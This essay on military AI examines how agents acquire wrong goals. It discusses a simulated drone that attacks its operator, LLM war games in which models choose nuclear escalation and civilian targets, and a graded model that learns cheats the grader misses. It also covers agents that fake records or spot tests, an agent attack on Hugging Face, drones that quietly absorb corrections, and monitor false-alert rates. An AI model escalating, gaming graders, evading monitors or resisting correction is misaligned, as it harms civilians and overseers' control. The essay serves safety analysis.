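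The point totals depend on two strange design choices. The simulator has to award points for forbidden strikes, and the drone has to treat silence from the operator as permission. If the drone needed a positive order before each strike, destroying the tower would leave it with no strikes and no points. The simulation also has to include the operator and the tower as targets the drone can attack. A competent engineer would probably avoid this design, but only after thinking about what the drone might learn to pursue, which nobody needs to do for a guided missile.

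### Dogfights in a simulator

A real experiment in 2020 produced a milder version of the same problem. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which agents from eight teams fought one another in simulated F-16s armed only with guns. A small company called Heron Systems had trained the winning agent by reinforcement learning. After winning the trials, the agent beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot in all five simulated fights.

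The agent owed much of its success in the simulator to head-on gun attacks, in which it fired in the brief moment as the two aircraft rushed towards each other. Air Force rules bar pilots from practising such attacks because the aircraft could collide. The agent also received exact information about its opponent's position, which real sensors would not provide, so the tactic might not be possible in a real fight.

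This looks like a badly specified contest. The agent tried to win, as it was trained to, but the contest left out a limit that matters to pilots of real aircraft. A commander might accept the risk of a collision in a desperate battle. The result does not show whether the agent had learned to win fights in general or to value head-on attacks for their own sake. To find out, researchers would have to test it in fights where a head-on attack would lose.

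DARPA later continued this work in real flight with the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI agents can fly. In September 2023, the aircraft flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA said that the safety pilots on board never had to take over during the dogfights, and that the team had made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. This is encouraging evidence that engineers can build in a limit once they know about it, but weaker evidence about how AI agents would handle limits that nobody has thought to write down.

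### Language models in a nuclear crisis

War games with language models have produced more alarming headlines. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models play a simple game in which eight imaginary countries chose their actions over 14 simulated days. All five models, which are now obsolete, escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes.

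In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate tournament. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose from 30 actions described in words. Each action also had a numerical value, not shown to the players, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with the first battlefield use of nuclear weapons at 450.

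At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. The models never chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. The most accommodating action they chose was returning their forces to the starting line, which made up 6.9 percent of their choices.

Much of this could come from the game itself. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A player that conceded therefore lost territory unless its opponent conceded at least as much. The models could have learned this from the results of earlier turns, which they could see. Some instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, the players were told that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that backing down would set off a wave of defections by allies. A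 player that used nuclear weapons under those conditions may only have been playing the game well.

The game can't explain why the models differed so much from one another. In one scenario about keeping allies, GPT-5.2 played against a copy of itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling even as one of them slowly lost territory. Claude and Gemini reached a threat of strategic nuclear strikes in the same scenario and finished in 16 turns. GPT-5.2 also changed markedly when a game had a fixed deadline:

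| Result in Payne's tournament | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4's wins against other models | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash's wins against other models | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2's wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Median of GPT-5.2's highest action in each game | 175 | 900 |
| Share of GPT-5.2's games in which it crossed the 450 threshold | 17% | 100% |

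The clearest departure from the game's objective was GPT-5.2's restraint. Without a deadline, it kept avoiding escalation even though this made it lose. Payne suggests that it learned this from training in which people rewarded answers they judged harmless, but acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove it. Many commanders would prefer a player that avoids nuclear war, even if it loses, to one that starts a nuclear war and wins, so the learned objective may have been closer to what people want than the score was.

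GPT-5.2 abandoned that restraint when a deadline made defeat certain, but it still did not choose all-out nuclear war. It reached that level twice because the game randomly made some actions more extreme than the player intended. Gemini made the tournament's only deliberate choice of all-out war, in the scenario that urged a first strike.

A learned disposition seems the best explanation for GPT-5.2's behavior. Something like "avoid nuclear use unless the alternative is losing" predicts its choices fairly well. A model with a fixed aim of escalating would have escalated in the open-ended games, and one with a fixed aim of avoiding nuclear weapons would have kept avoiding them under deadlines. The disposition could count as a learned objective under the behavioral definition used here, but it is very different from a secret wish for war. It would still matter to a military planner, because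 anyone who tested the model only without deadlines would have thought it far more restrained than it was.

The evidence has large gaps. No scenario was run both with and without a deadline, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario's other features. No version of the game had a score that rewarded a peaceful settlement. If a model kept escalating in such a version, a badly specified game would no longer be a good explanation. People did not play the same games for comparison. Payne notes that an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China crisis, and found the models significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

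### Models that chose civilian targets

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested decisions closer to those a commander makes daily. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 played countries in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. The benchmark recorded how often the models chose civilian targets, which the law of war forbids, and scored each strike for expected harm to civilians.

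All three models broke the rule against attacking civilian targets, at rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini. The average harm score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Drinkall concludes that choosing which model to deploy also means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept.

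These results are a warning about using an off-the-shelf model to propose military options, because a lawful commander would insist on sparing civilians. They are weaker evidence that the models pursued the wrong goals. None of the models was a military system, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how a version adapted for military use would behave. The rise in harm could mean that the models became less restrained over time, or that they were responding to a more violent crisis. A model that picks a hospital because it gets the law wrong needs a different remedy from one that can state the rule correctly but breaks it to win.

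The large difference between LLaMA and Gemini is harder to explain as an effect of the game. Like the differences in Payne's tournament, it suggests that models acquire dispositions in training that their military users did not choose. Developers have since replaced the models used in both studies, so the measured rates are weak evidence about current systems.

### Does war make a wrong goal more likely to surface?

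CNAS thinks it might, mainly because war and a disruptive enemy keep putting systems in situations they did not meet in training.

A second reason is that developers usually train commercial models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but a military operation may require a model to keep secrets from some users, deceive an enemy or help to use force. The model then has to learn that these actions are right only when someone with authority has ordered them. CNAS worries that behavior learned for authorized cases could spread to others. For instance, a model trained to deceive an enemy's sensors might become more willing to mislead its own operators.

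CNAS also suggests that stories about misbehaving AI can contribute to the problem. There is some evidence that examples of misbehaving AI in a model's training data make the model more likely to misbehave. Military AI that turns on its operators is a familiar plot, and Hamilton's drone is now one of those stories. This is the most speculative of the three reasons, and it applies only to models that learn from large amounts of text.

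Some military conditions could limit what an AI system does in pursuit of a wrong goal, though they would not correct the goal itself. Classified networks can be isolated from the internet, operators can withhold permissions, and a chain of command can require approval for each important action. CNAS expects pressure to loosen these precautions as models become more capable, because an agent with wider access is more useful.

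CNAS admits that research is limited on whether military settings make models more likely to misbehave. The studies described above do not settle the question. Payne and Drinkall placed all their games in a military setting, with no civilian version for comparison. A higher failure rate in wartime would not settle the question either, because some of the failures could be ordinary recognition errors, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues also expect unfamiliar conditions to cause.

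A better experiment would give the same agent two versions of a task, such as restoring a hospital's network and an air base's network, with identical tools, permissions and obstacles. Researchers would count how often it exceeded its authority in each. If the true rates were 2 percent and 4 percent, they would need about 1,140 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, which is manageable with a software agent. They would also have to check whether the agent recognised either version as a test, since a dramatic military scenario may be easier to spot as fiction than a dull hospital one.

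## Does treating AI as a subordinate bring the problem into view?

Armed forces have always relied on people whose aims may differ from their commander's, and they have ways of managing that risk. Some officers want to manage AI agents the same way, as subordinates instead of tools. This seems like an improvement, because commanders have to consider what their subordinates are trying to do, which they don't do with tools. But the methods that work on people depend on things people have in common, which a trained model may lack.

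### Commanding agents instead of using them

In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026), a US Air Force cyber officer, objects to the Pentagon's habit of urging its staff to "use" AI, because people use tools but command forces. Nichols would put agents in units under human commanders and qualify each model on the tasks its mission requires. A general score is not enough, because models' abilities are uneven. In METR's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

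Commanders would then tell the agents the purpose of the mission, let them work out the method, and learn how far to trust them by watching how they perform when cut off from headquarters. People would be responsible for all the risk. Nichols proposes trying this for a year with about six officers, each commanding agents with help from a staff that includes a lawyer and someone who certifies the models. The units would start with intelligence and cyber operations and would not use physical force. They would record model versions, orders, the tasks that agents gave one another and every human intervention. These records would help investigators whether they thought of the agents as subordinates or as tools.

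Nichols's evidence that agents can follow a commander's purpose comes from a hobby. Since 2023, Nichols has run dozens of agents on home computers to buy underpriced AI hardware before resellers do. Nobody else audits the agents, their failures cost only Nichols's own money, and the article gives no count of them. This suggests that agents can do useful work under loose instructions, but it is weak evidence of how they would behave in a war.

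In June 2026, a national security memorandum ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons so that these systems "respect the chain of command". Nichols argues that respect requires a choice between following a rule and breaking it, and that agents are more than tools because they have this choice. This makes disobedience the main worry, but the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin was doing what training had taught it to do, not breaking a rule.

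### Mission command

Nichols wants to extend mission command to AI agents. Under mission command, commanders give subordinates the purpose of an operation and leave the method to them. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) traces the idea to Prussian reformers, who realised that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff. A commander states the purpose and the desired result in a short paragraph called the commander's intent. When orders no longer fit the situation, subordinates have a duty to depart from them. If they can't reach their commander, they should act anyway, as long as they stay within that intent.

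The Army gives the example of the invasion of Sicily in July 1943, when high winds scattered American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever enemy positions and communication lines they found nearby, and the most exaggerated German reports put their number at ten times the real figure. The paratroopers' detailed orders no longer applied, but they knew the purpose of the operation and wanted it to succeed.

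An agent cut off on an enemy network would be in a similar position, except that its commander can't assume it shares the purpose. Its next actions would depend on the objective it learned in training. Losing contact may also put it in situations that training did not cover, where a proxy goal is most likely to differ from the intended one. Mission command therefore gives an agent the most freedom when it is cut off, which is also when a wrong goal would do the most harm.

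Before an operation, commanders can check whether a subordinate has understood their orders. In April 1864, Ulysses Grant ordered William Sherman to break up a Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources, left the method to him and asked to see his plan. Sherman's reply restated the purpose and added that he would keep the Confederates too busy to send troops against Grant. A commander could ask an AI agent for a similar reply, and the reply would probably reveal many misunderstandings. But a language model can explain an order correctly and still not follow it. Some of the models that had learned to choose option A worked out in writing that another option was correct, then picked A.

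### What the commander cannot see

The relationship between a commander and a subordinate is an example of what economists call the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your aims when you cannot fully observe what they do. The commander is the principal and the subordinate is the agent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies the theory to AI and describes how the principal lacks information both before and after delegating a task.

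Before delegating, the principal doesn't know everything about the agent's abilities and character. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) treats a model's degree of alignment as one of these hidden characteristics and suggests that organisations screen models before adopting them. An analyst who followed this advice would at least look for goal divergence. But principal-agent theory usually assumes that the agent knows what the principal does not. A dishonest recruit knows he is dishonest, but a model's learned objective may be hidden from everyone, including its developer, and the model may be unable to report it.

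After delegating, the principal can't see everything the agent does. Monitoring helps, but the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* notes that the more it costs, the less intrusive it is likely to be. Having people watch an agent that takes thousands of steps is expensive, so a commander may be tempted to check only the result, which is the kind of check an agent with a proxy goal is most likely to pass.

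Orders also leave things out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this to contracts, which rarely cover every contingency. A contract to buy peas, for example, may not specify what the buyer owes if the peas are rotten. An agent with incomplete orders has to fill the gaps itself, and it may read the orders too literally or too loosely.

Suppose a commander tells an agent to keep a base's fuel-tracking server online. An agent that reads the order too literally might keep the server running even though its database is corrupted. One that reads it too loosely might take over a nearby hospital's server as a backup. The commander can fix both misunderstandings by adding that the data must be usable and that the agent must stay on the base's own machines.

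Now suppose the agent learned in training to keep a status display green. It may obey both additions but then alter the program that checks the database. Clarifying an order and watching for the same failure in a new form is therefore an easy way to tell a misunderstanding from a wrong goal, though it isn't conclusive, because the agent could have misunderstood the new order too.

### Armed servants

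In *Armed Servants*, Feaver (2003) uses principal-agent theory to explain how civilians control the military. The civilians are the principal, and the military is an agent that can either "work" or "shirk". *Agency Theory*, an essay on applying Feaver's ideas in Africa, explains that shirking includes working hard towards a goal that civilian leaders do not share, as well as laziness.

*Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) examines two American cases. Douglas MacArthur defied President Truman during the Korean War, and Colin Powell scuttled President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. Both generals actively opposed the president's policy, and neither case was a simple misunderstanding. Shirking in this broad sense, which covers more than idleness, would include an agent that competently pursues a proxy goal. The tool framing has no category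 for such an agent.

However, Feaver can say in advance what officers are likely to want. They prefer policies that do not needlessly risk their lives and that give them overwhelming superiority in battle. They also value honour and freedom from civilian interference. Civilians therefore know where to look for shirking, such as in exaggerated threat estimates. A similar list would not have led anyone to predict that the CoinRun agent would learn to go right.

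Many of Feaver's methods of control could still work on AI agents. Civilians can limit the authority they delegate, select officers carefully, order audits and take authority back. Limiting what an agent can do is especially useful, because it works whatever goal the agent is pursuing. But Feaver also argues that the military's obedience depends on whether it expects civilians to detect and punish shirking. This part is much harder to apply to a model.

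### What would deter a model?

Suppose a soldier gains 10 by shirking and loses 100 if caught. If inspectors catch the soldier with probability *q*, the expected gain from shirking is 10 − 100*q*, which is negative when *q* is above 10 percent. If inspections always reveal shirking, inspecting slightly more than one job in ten deters even a completely selfish soldier.

Feaver adds that principals do not always punish the shirking they discover. If superiors punish only half the soldiers they catch, the expected gain from shirking is 10 − 50*q*, so they have to inspect more than 20 percent of jobs to deter it.

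If a deployed model loses nothing by getting caught, its expected gain is 10 even when people inspect every job. The prospect of inspection therefore does not deter it, though inspectors can still stop it. The threat of being switched off would deter only a model that also had a reason to resist being switched off. Developers could try to give models money or freedom that could be taken away, but Kolt warns that this could create the conflicts of interest that principals want to avoid.

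*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports an experiment with sanctions in a simulated society of language-model agents. The agents could read the sanctions they received, but the median time before a sanctioned agent committed another crime was one hour of game time. One agent, called Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and carried on. It had instructions to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict rather than as a penalty.

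This is weak evidence about models in general, because the other agents received only three sanctions between them and Anchor was arguably doing what it had been told to do. But the experiment illustrates why a sanction works only if the agent can read it and has an objective that gives it a reason to avoid being sanctioned.

Training can do part of the job of punishment. Suppose a model gets 10 more points for cheating than for honest work, but loses 100 when the grader catches it. The arithmetic is the same as for the soldier, so training discourages cheating if the grader catches it more than 10 percent of the time. Training instills a habit rather than a fear of future punishment, so the effect may last in the field even when nobody is inspecting.

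However, the grader has to catch each kind of cheating more than 10 percent of the time. Suppose it catches an obvious cheat 40 percent of the time and a subtle one 2 percent of the time. On average, the obvious cheat scores 30 points less than honest work, while the subtle one scores 8 points more. If the model tries both equally often, the grader catches 21 percent of all cheating, which is above the threshold. But training still makes the subtle cheat more common, so the army gets a model that cheats mainly in ways the grader usually misses.

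Training also can't penalize behavior in situations it doesn't include. If the model does something wrong after delivery, a commander can reprimand it, but the reprimand doesn't change the model's weights, so any effect lasts only while the reprimand remains in the text the model reads. The developer can retrain the model, though that is closer to repairing a machine than to punishing a soldier.

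The difference matters for a wider debate about AI. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that the fear of AI systems seizing control does not fit what economists know about agents who fail their principals. *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* replies that human agents do betray their principals when they can get away with it. Hanson's argument therefore depends on institutions or rivals being able to stop AI systems from abusing their power. The reply seems right about punishment, because evidence from people who have something to lose can't show how a model would behave if it had nothing to lose from punishment.

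### What human subordinates share, and how they differ

In the Army's view, trust comes partly from a common background, education and understanding of doctrine. When new teams form quickly in a large war, the Army tells commanders to assume a basic level of trust until events prove them wrong. This is reasonable among soldiers because a commander meeting a new lieutenant has already met many others like them. Soldiers have usually had similar training, want to survive and know that misconduct could end their careers or put them in prison.

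A model doesn't have the background that shapes a human officer's conduct. It has probably processed more writing about military honour than any officer has read, but being able to describe honour doesn't mean it will act honourably. Nichols accepts that an agent has "no career to end and, in law, no guilty mind to hold", and concludes that the commander must carry the responsibility that the agent can't. But holding the commander responsible for a failure doesn't give the agent any reason to avoid one.

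The Army also bases trust on competence, character and commitment. Nichols's qualification tests measure competence. Observing agents when they are out of contact comes closer to testing character, but a clean record from those observations has the same statistical limits as any other clean record. A language model may also detect that the exercise is a test or falsify parts of its record, as METR found some agents had done at OpenAI.

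Human subordinates also differ from one another in ways that protect the force. Suppose each of 100 human operators has a 1 percent chance of misjudging a certain situation, and their mistakes are independent. On average, one of them gets it wrong, and the chance that ten or more do is less than one in ten million. Now suppose 100 copies of a model replace them, and there is a 1 percent chance that the model has a flaw that makes every copy fail. The average number of failures is still one, but the chance that all 100 fail together is 1 percent. Having one copy check another's work would not help if both have the same flaw.

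Real copies are not quite this uniform, because their harnesses may differ and their errors can vary between attempts. Shared weights make simultaneous failure more likely but don't guarantee it.

Nichols recognises the danger but also sees an opportunity in it, because a commander who finds a flaw in one copy can look for it in all of them and retrain the model. That is an advantage over a human force, but only if somebody recognises that the first failure came from a flaw in the model before the other copies fail in the same way.

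### Disobedience, misunderstanding or a wrong goal?

Thinking of agents as subordinates can direct attention to their refusals, as Nichols's approach shows. Suppliers train many models to refuse certain requests. Nichols suppresses these refusals with a technique called abliteration, then tests the model again because the technique is imprecise. Nichols says the armed services could do the same, provided officials certify each altered model before a unit receives it.

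When an agent refuses an order, the commander can see that it has disobeyed. But an agent with a wrong goal may accept every order and then do something that only looks like success. Removing its refusals could make it seem more obedient without bringing its goal any closer to the commander's. Nichols wants commanders to control a model's weights so that specialists can examine its internal activity. That is a more promising way to find a wrong goal, though still difficult.

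An analyst who thought of AI as a subordinate in the everyday sense would thus mainly expect disobedience and misunderstanding. Principal-agent theory also predicts that the agent's aims may differ from the principal's in ways the principal can't see. An analyst who used this theory would be more likely to notice goal divergence than one who thought of AI only as a tool.

That analyst might still look for the wrong aims. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) uses the theory to study agents that secretly pursue goals such as survival. The incidents of 2026 give more evidence of agents pursuing a less dramatic goal, making their work look acceptable to whoever checks it. Kolt warns against looking only at motives, since AI agents often cause harm because they are not competent enough for the task. But the CoinRun agent was competent and had no obvious self-interest.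 To explain its behavior, an analyst would have to examine where the coin was during training, and the theory of subordinates gives no reason to do that.

Treating AI as a subordinate could lead to too much trust, depending on how much of the Army's doctrine commanders adopt. The Army tells them to consider risk, training, trust and shared understanding when deciding how much freedom to give a subordinate. A new agent would do badly on most of these, so a commander who followed this advice strictly would keep it under tight control. But the attraction of mission command is the freedom it allows, and calling an agent a subordinate may encourage commanders to give it the basic trust they would give a new soldier.

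Nichols's plan to let agents carry on when cut off requires more trust than good results on qualification tests can justify. An Army manual from 1941 warned soldiers that their superiors would censure inaction more severely than an error of judgment. If nobody has established what objective an agent has learned, it would usually be safer to reverse that rule and have the agent stop, or take only a few approved actions, when it loses contact.

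## What do the insider and accident framings predict?

Security officers, like commanders, depend on people whose aims they can't see, but they worry more about access than obedience. An armed force has to give some of its members secrets and passwords that they could use to do great damage, so it monitors how they use them. Some researchers want it to monitor AI models in the same way. Accident researchers, by contrast, expect disasters even when everyone involved is trying to do the right thing.

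### Authorised access and harmful action

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) proposes that the US government treat the models it deploys in sensitive work as insiders. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, most of whom work at the testing organisation Apollo Research, published the memorandum in June, a few weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

US policy defines insider risk as the threat that someone will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. An investigator therefore has to show only that the insider had authorised access and did something that could cause damage. An official who carelessly leaves secret papers on a train would count, because malice isn't required. The definition suits trained models well, because nobody can yet read a large model's objective from its weights, and a dispute over whether it intended harm might never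 be settled.

Models already have the access. Some run on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the agents that staff build on GenAI.mil may handle its most sensitive unclassified data. Pistillo and colleagues also count a "special understanding" of an organisation as a kind of access. A model could gain this by searching an agency's networks for weaknesses, for example. Their human comparisons include Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who passed counterintelligence secrets to a foreign state, and Terry Childs, an engineer who denied San Francisco's administrators control of parts of the city's network.

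Pistillo and colleagues then match behaviours seen in experiments to offences under existing rules. Whistleblowing, in which a model reports information without telling the organisation that runs it, would be a leak if the information were classified. Blackmail could also be a leak. Sabotage means tampering with a task or system, and a model that copied itself or its weights to another machine might be stealing government property. A model could make any of these worse by secretly gaining extra privileges, lying, or disabling its human or automated oversight. It could also reveal secrets by mistake. They acknowledge that misbehaviour in tests designed to provoke it does not show that a deployed model will do the same.

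The list covers more than goal divergence. A spill requires no goal, and a whistleblowing model might be applying a value its developer wanted it to have. A developer who has to retrain the model needs to know what caused the harm, even though a guard can stop it without knowing.

Most existing rules define an insider as "a person" or as "personnel", so insider-risk programs may have no duty to monitor a model. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that this could make models a greater risk than people, who are at least monitored. That may be too strong, because models can also be overseen outside insider-risk programs. Army Cyber Command, for instance, restricts what its network agents may do, even though it does not call them insiders.

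The memorandum recommends that officials test each model adversarially in conditions that resemble its actual job. Once the model is deployed, they should monitor it continuously and block harmful actions as it attempts them. They should also add controls that would prevent harm even if the model got past both the tests and the monitors. Pistillo and colleagues want officials to have a written list of behaviors for which a model would lose its access, and to keep checking its reliability for as long as it is in service.

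Monitoring at this scale is hard because even a fairly accurate monitor can raise far more false alerts than true ones. Staff ran GenAI.mil agents 1.1 million times in under five weeks. Suppose one run in 10,000 included a harmful action, and a monitor caught 95 percent of those but also flagged 1 percent of the harmless runs. It would raise about 105 true alerts and 11,000 false ones, so security officers would have to check more than 100 alerts to find each real case. Tired staff might start dismissing alerts, as OpenAI's on-call staff did with one in June. If the monitor flagged only 0.01 percent of harmless runs, about half of its alerts would be real.

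### Is a model like a human insider?

Pistillo and colleagues say that the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. This is reasonable as a claim about damage, since a leaked war plan is just as useful to an enemy whoever leaked it, and that is enough reason to extend the rules. But in their conclusion they go further and describe the models themselves as functionally indistinguishable from human personnel. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) contains a good deal of evidence against that.

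OpenAI's agents wrote out much of their reasoning. Although this record can be incomplete, it gives a view of the agents' thinking that no security officer has ever had of a human suspect's. Hanssen, for example, concealed his spying for decades. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system, which reads models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but the system was not running on that test. The estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using lessons from the incident, and because other models have suspected they were being tested without writing it down.

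A model's behavior also depends heavily on its setup. OpenAI measured a hundredfold drop in attacks when it ran the same model with a different harness and different instructions. New workplace rules are unlikely to change an employee's loyalty that much. A model's security clearance would therefore have to cover its weights, harness and instructions, and lapse when any of them changed.

A model, unlike a recruit, can also be copied, so testers can put it through the same temptation thousands of times. If it fails, they can withdraw every copy at once, as OpenAI did when it quarantined the weights of its research model. But copies of one model don't all act alike. Some of OpenAI's agents saw what the others were doing and declined to join, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. If each of 1,200 independent copies had a 0.5 percent chance of starting an attack,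 there would be a 99.8 percent chance that at least one did. Copies that can read one another's messages are not independent, so the first to misbehave may recruit others.

Investigators who vet people look for warning signs such as debts, grievances and foreign ties, but a model has none of these. It may, however, tend to make its work look acceptable to whoever checks it. A background check would not reveal that tendency, so adversarial testing is a better way to vet a model.

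The July agents were outsiders to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before OpenAI had identified itself as the source, describes an intrusion run entirely by an autonomous agent system. An insider program at OpenAI might have caught the agents as they left its systems, but one at Hugging Face would have been watching Hugging Face's own people.

### Accidents that nobody's goals explain

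In the 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents sooner or later, however careful their operators are. These systems are complex, so their parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, so trouble in one part spreads before anyone can step in. In more loosely coupled systems, people have time to notice a problem and improvise.

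*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) retells Perrow's best-known example, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Someone had left a valve closed in the emergency cooling system, and a repair tag hid the light that would have revealed it. Then a pressure valve stuck open, and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one.

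None of those faults was remarkable, but there are far more combinations of faults than anyone can test. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts and 161,700 groups of three, and its operators and surroundings add more combinations.

Scharre applies the theory to autonomous weapons. The damage a faulty weapon can do depends on how dangerous its task is and how long people take to correct it. If a person must approve each shot, the crew can stop after the first mistake. If a battery fires every ten seconds by itself and its crew needs two minutes to realise that something is wrong, it will launch 12 missiles in error. If nobody can intervene, it could keep firing until it runs out of ammunition, and so could other batteries with the same flaw. In war, an enemy also tries to cause such failures by hacking the weapon, feeding it false data or exploiting its predictable habits.

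Scharre defines failure as any behavior that departs from what the operator intends, a definition broad enough to include pursuing a wrong goal. But Scharre lists familiar causes, such as malfunctions, software bugs, hacking and human error, and assumes that autonomous systems "will do precisely what they are programmed to do". Scharre allows in a footnote that machines with general intelligence might cause more serious problems. The Cipher Brief's *A Revolution in Artificial Intelligence* quotes Scharre as saying that normal accidents can happen even in rule-based systems that use no deep learning.

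The theory's great advantage is that it does not depend on the systems' goals. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 percent of its value in minutes. According to the official report, an automated program had made a very large sale in 20 minutes instead of the usual several hours, and high-speed trading programs reacted to it and to one another. Other researchers dispute this account, and prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market. If the official account is right, though, each program may have done what its owner wanted, in which case checking them one at a time for a wrong goal would have found nothing. The same thing could happen between two armies' agents, and Scharre notes that war has no equivalent of a regulator who can suspend trading.

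#### The Patriot as a normal accident

The loss of the US Navy F/A-18 in April 2003 fits the theory well. After a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado, crews kept their batteries on standby to prevent automatic launches, but this precaution contributed to the second shootdown. Interference created a false ballistic missile track, possibly because the Army had arranged its radars unusually. An operator switched the battery from standby to "ready" to prepare for the missile, and because the battery was in automatic-fire mode, it launched immediately. Investigators never established why its missile hit the F/A-18, though the missile's seeker may have picked up the aircraft because it was nearby.

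Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, agrees that this was a largely unpredictable interaction, but objects to explaining the Tornado's loss the same way. Perrow's theory is about surprises, whereas tests had already shown that a Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. Calling that accident normal risks excusing people who knew about the fault and did not fix it.

Ding traces such accidents to the way armed forces buy software. Contractors build to written requirements, and soldiers get to comment near the end, when changes are slow and expensive. John Hawley, the Army psychologist who studied Patriot, recalled that an insect could change the settings on one early control panel by landing on it, but the Army fielded the panel anyway. Official inquiries tend to focus on other causes. After the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people,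 the 153-page investigation report mentioned the captain more than 70 times but never named RCA, which built the ship's combat system.

Ding writes about ordinary software, but the argument applies more strongly to trained systems. A learned objective also forms at the supplier, long before a crew sees the product. Of the accident research discussed here, Ding's comes closest to addressing where a wrong goal would come from.

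### Six ways to lose control of an agent

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, describes six failures that planning agents could add to these older dangers. Sahoo derived them from what agents are able to do and did not observe them in the field. The paper illustrates them with an invented mission by eight surveillance drones. Sahoo does not sort the failures by cause, but only two of them look like candidates for goal divergence:

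| Sahoo's failure | What happens | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent reads an order differently from the commander, sometimes because an enemy has planted false context | Misunderstanding or deception |
| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction, then replans so that little changes | Goal divergence or a false belief |
| Belief resistance | The agent trusts its own evidence over the operator's instructions | A false belief, or goal divergence if the agent should defer |
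| Commitment irreversibility | Many small, permitted actions add up to something nobody can undo | Poor limits on actions |
| State divergence | The operator's picture of what the agent is doing goes out of date | Poor communication |
| Cascade severance | Agents react defensively to one another and become harder to correct | Normal accident |

Belief resistance is the hardest to classify. An agent may fully share its commander's aim but resist an order because it thinks the commander has the facts wrong. However, the intended objective includes the limits a commander would insist on if asked, and most commanders would insist on having the last word. An agent that understands this and still resists has learned a different objective, even if it is right about the facts.

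In Sahoo's hypothetical mission, an enemy feeds the drones false sensor data about a valuable target. The commander tells them to disregard it. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40 percent of its sensor time away from the target. Sahoo divides the change in the drone's behavior by the change the commander ordered. The resulting ratio is 0.4, below the minimum of 0.6 Sahoo sets for a moderate correction.

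A false belief explains this apparent quiet defiance better than a wrong goal does. Once the commander erases the conclusions that the drone drew from the false data, the ratio for its next correction rises to 0.88. A drone with a wrong goal would probably have gone on absorbing corrections after its facts were right. Investigators could test a real agent the same way, by correcting its beliefs and seeing whether its behavior changes to match.

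Sahoo's control score is the lowest of six measures. At the worst moment of the mission, the measures are 0.91, 0.67, 0.58, 0.71, 0.80 and 1.0, so the score is 0.58 and the drones may take only reversible actions. If the score were the average, it would have been 0.78, and the commander would only have watched more closely. Taking the lowest figure is a sensible precaution, but none of the six directly measures what a drone has learned to pursue, so a drone whose proxy goal never conflicted with its orders would score well on all of them. Sahoo would test before deployment whether an agent understands orders as its operators mean them, which could expose a proxy goal if the test included a situation where that goal would change what the agent did.

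Some of these failures predate AI agents. The operator who switched the Patriot to "ready" apparently didn't realise, or had forgotten, that it was in automatic-fire mode, which is an example of state divergence. Sahoo acknowledges that traditional automation offers a partial precedent.

### Six descriptions compared

Defence writers also describe military AI as a weapon or an adviser, and each description leads to different checks. When a system is seen as a weapon, the main worry is that it will strike an unintended target. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons sets many requirements meant to make such strikes rarer and less damaging. When a system is seen as an adviser, the main worry is that people will accept its advice too readily, which researchers call automation bias.

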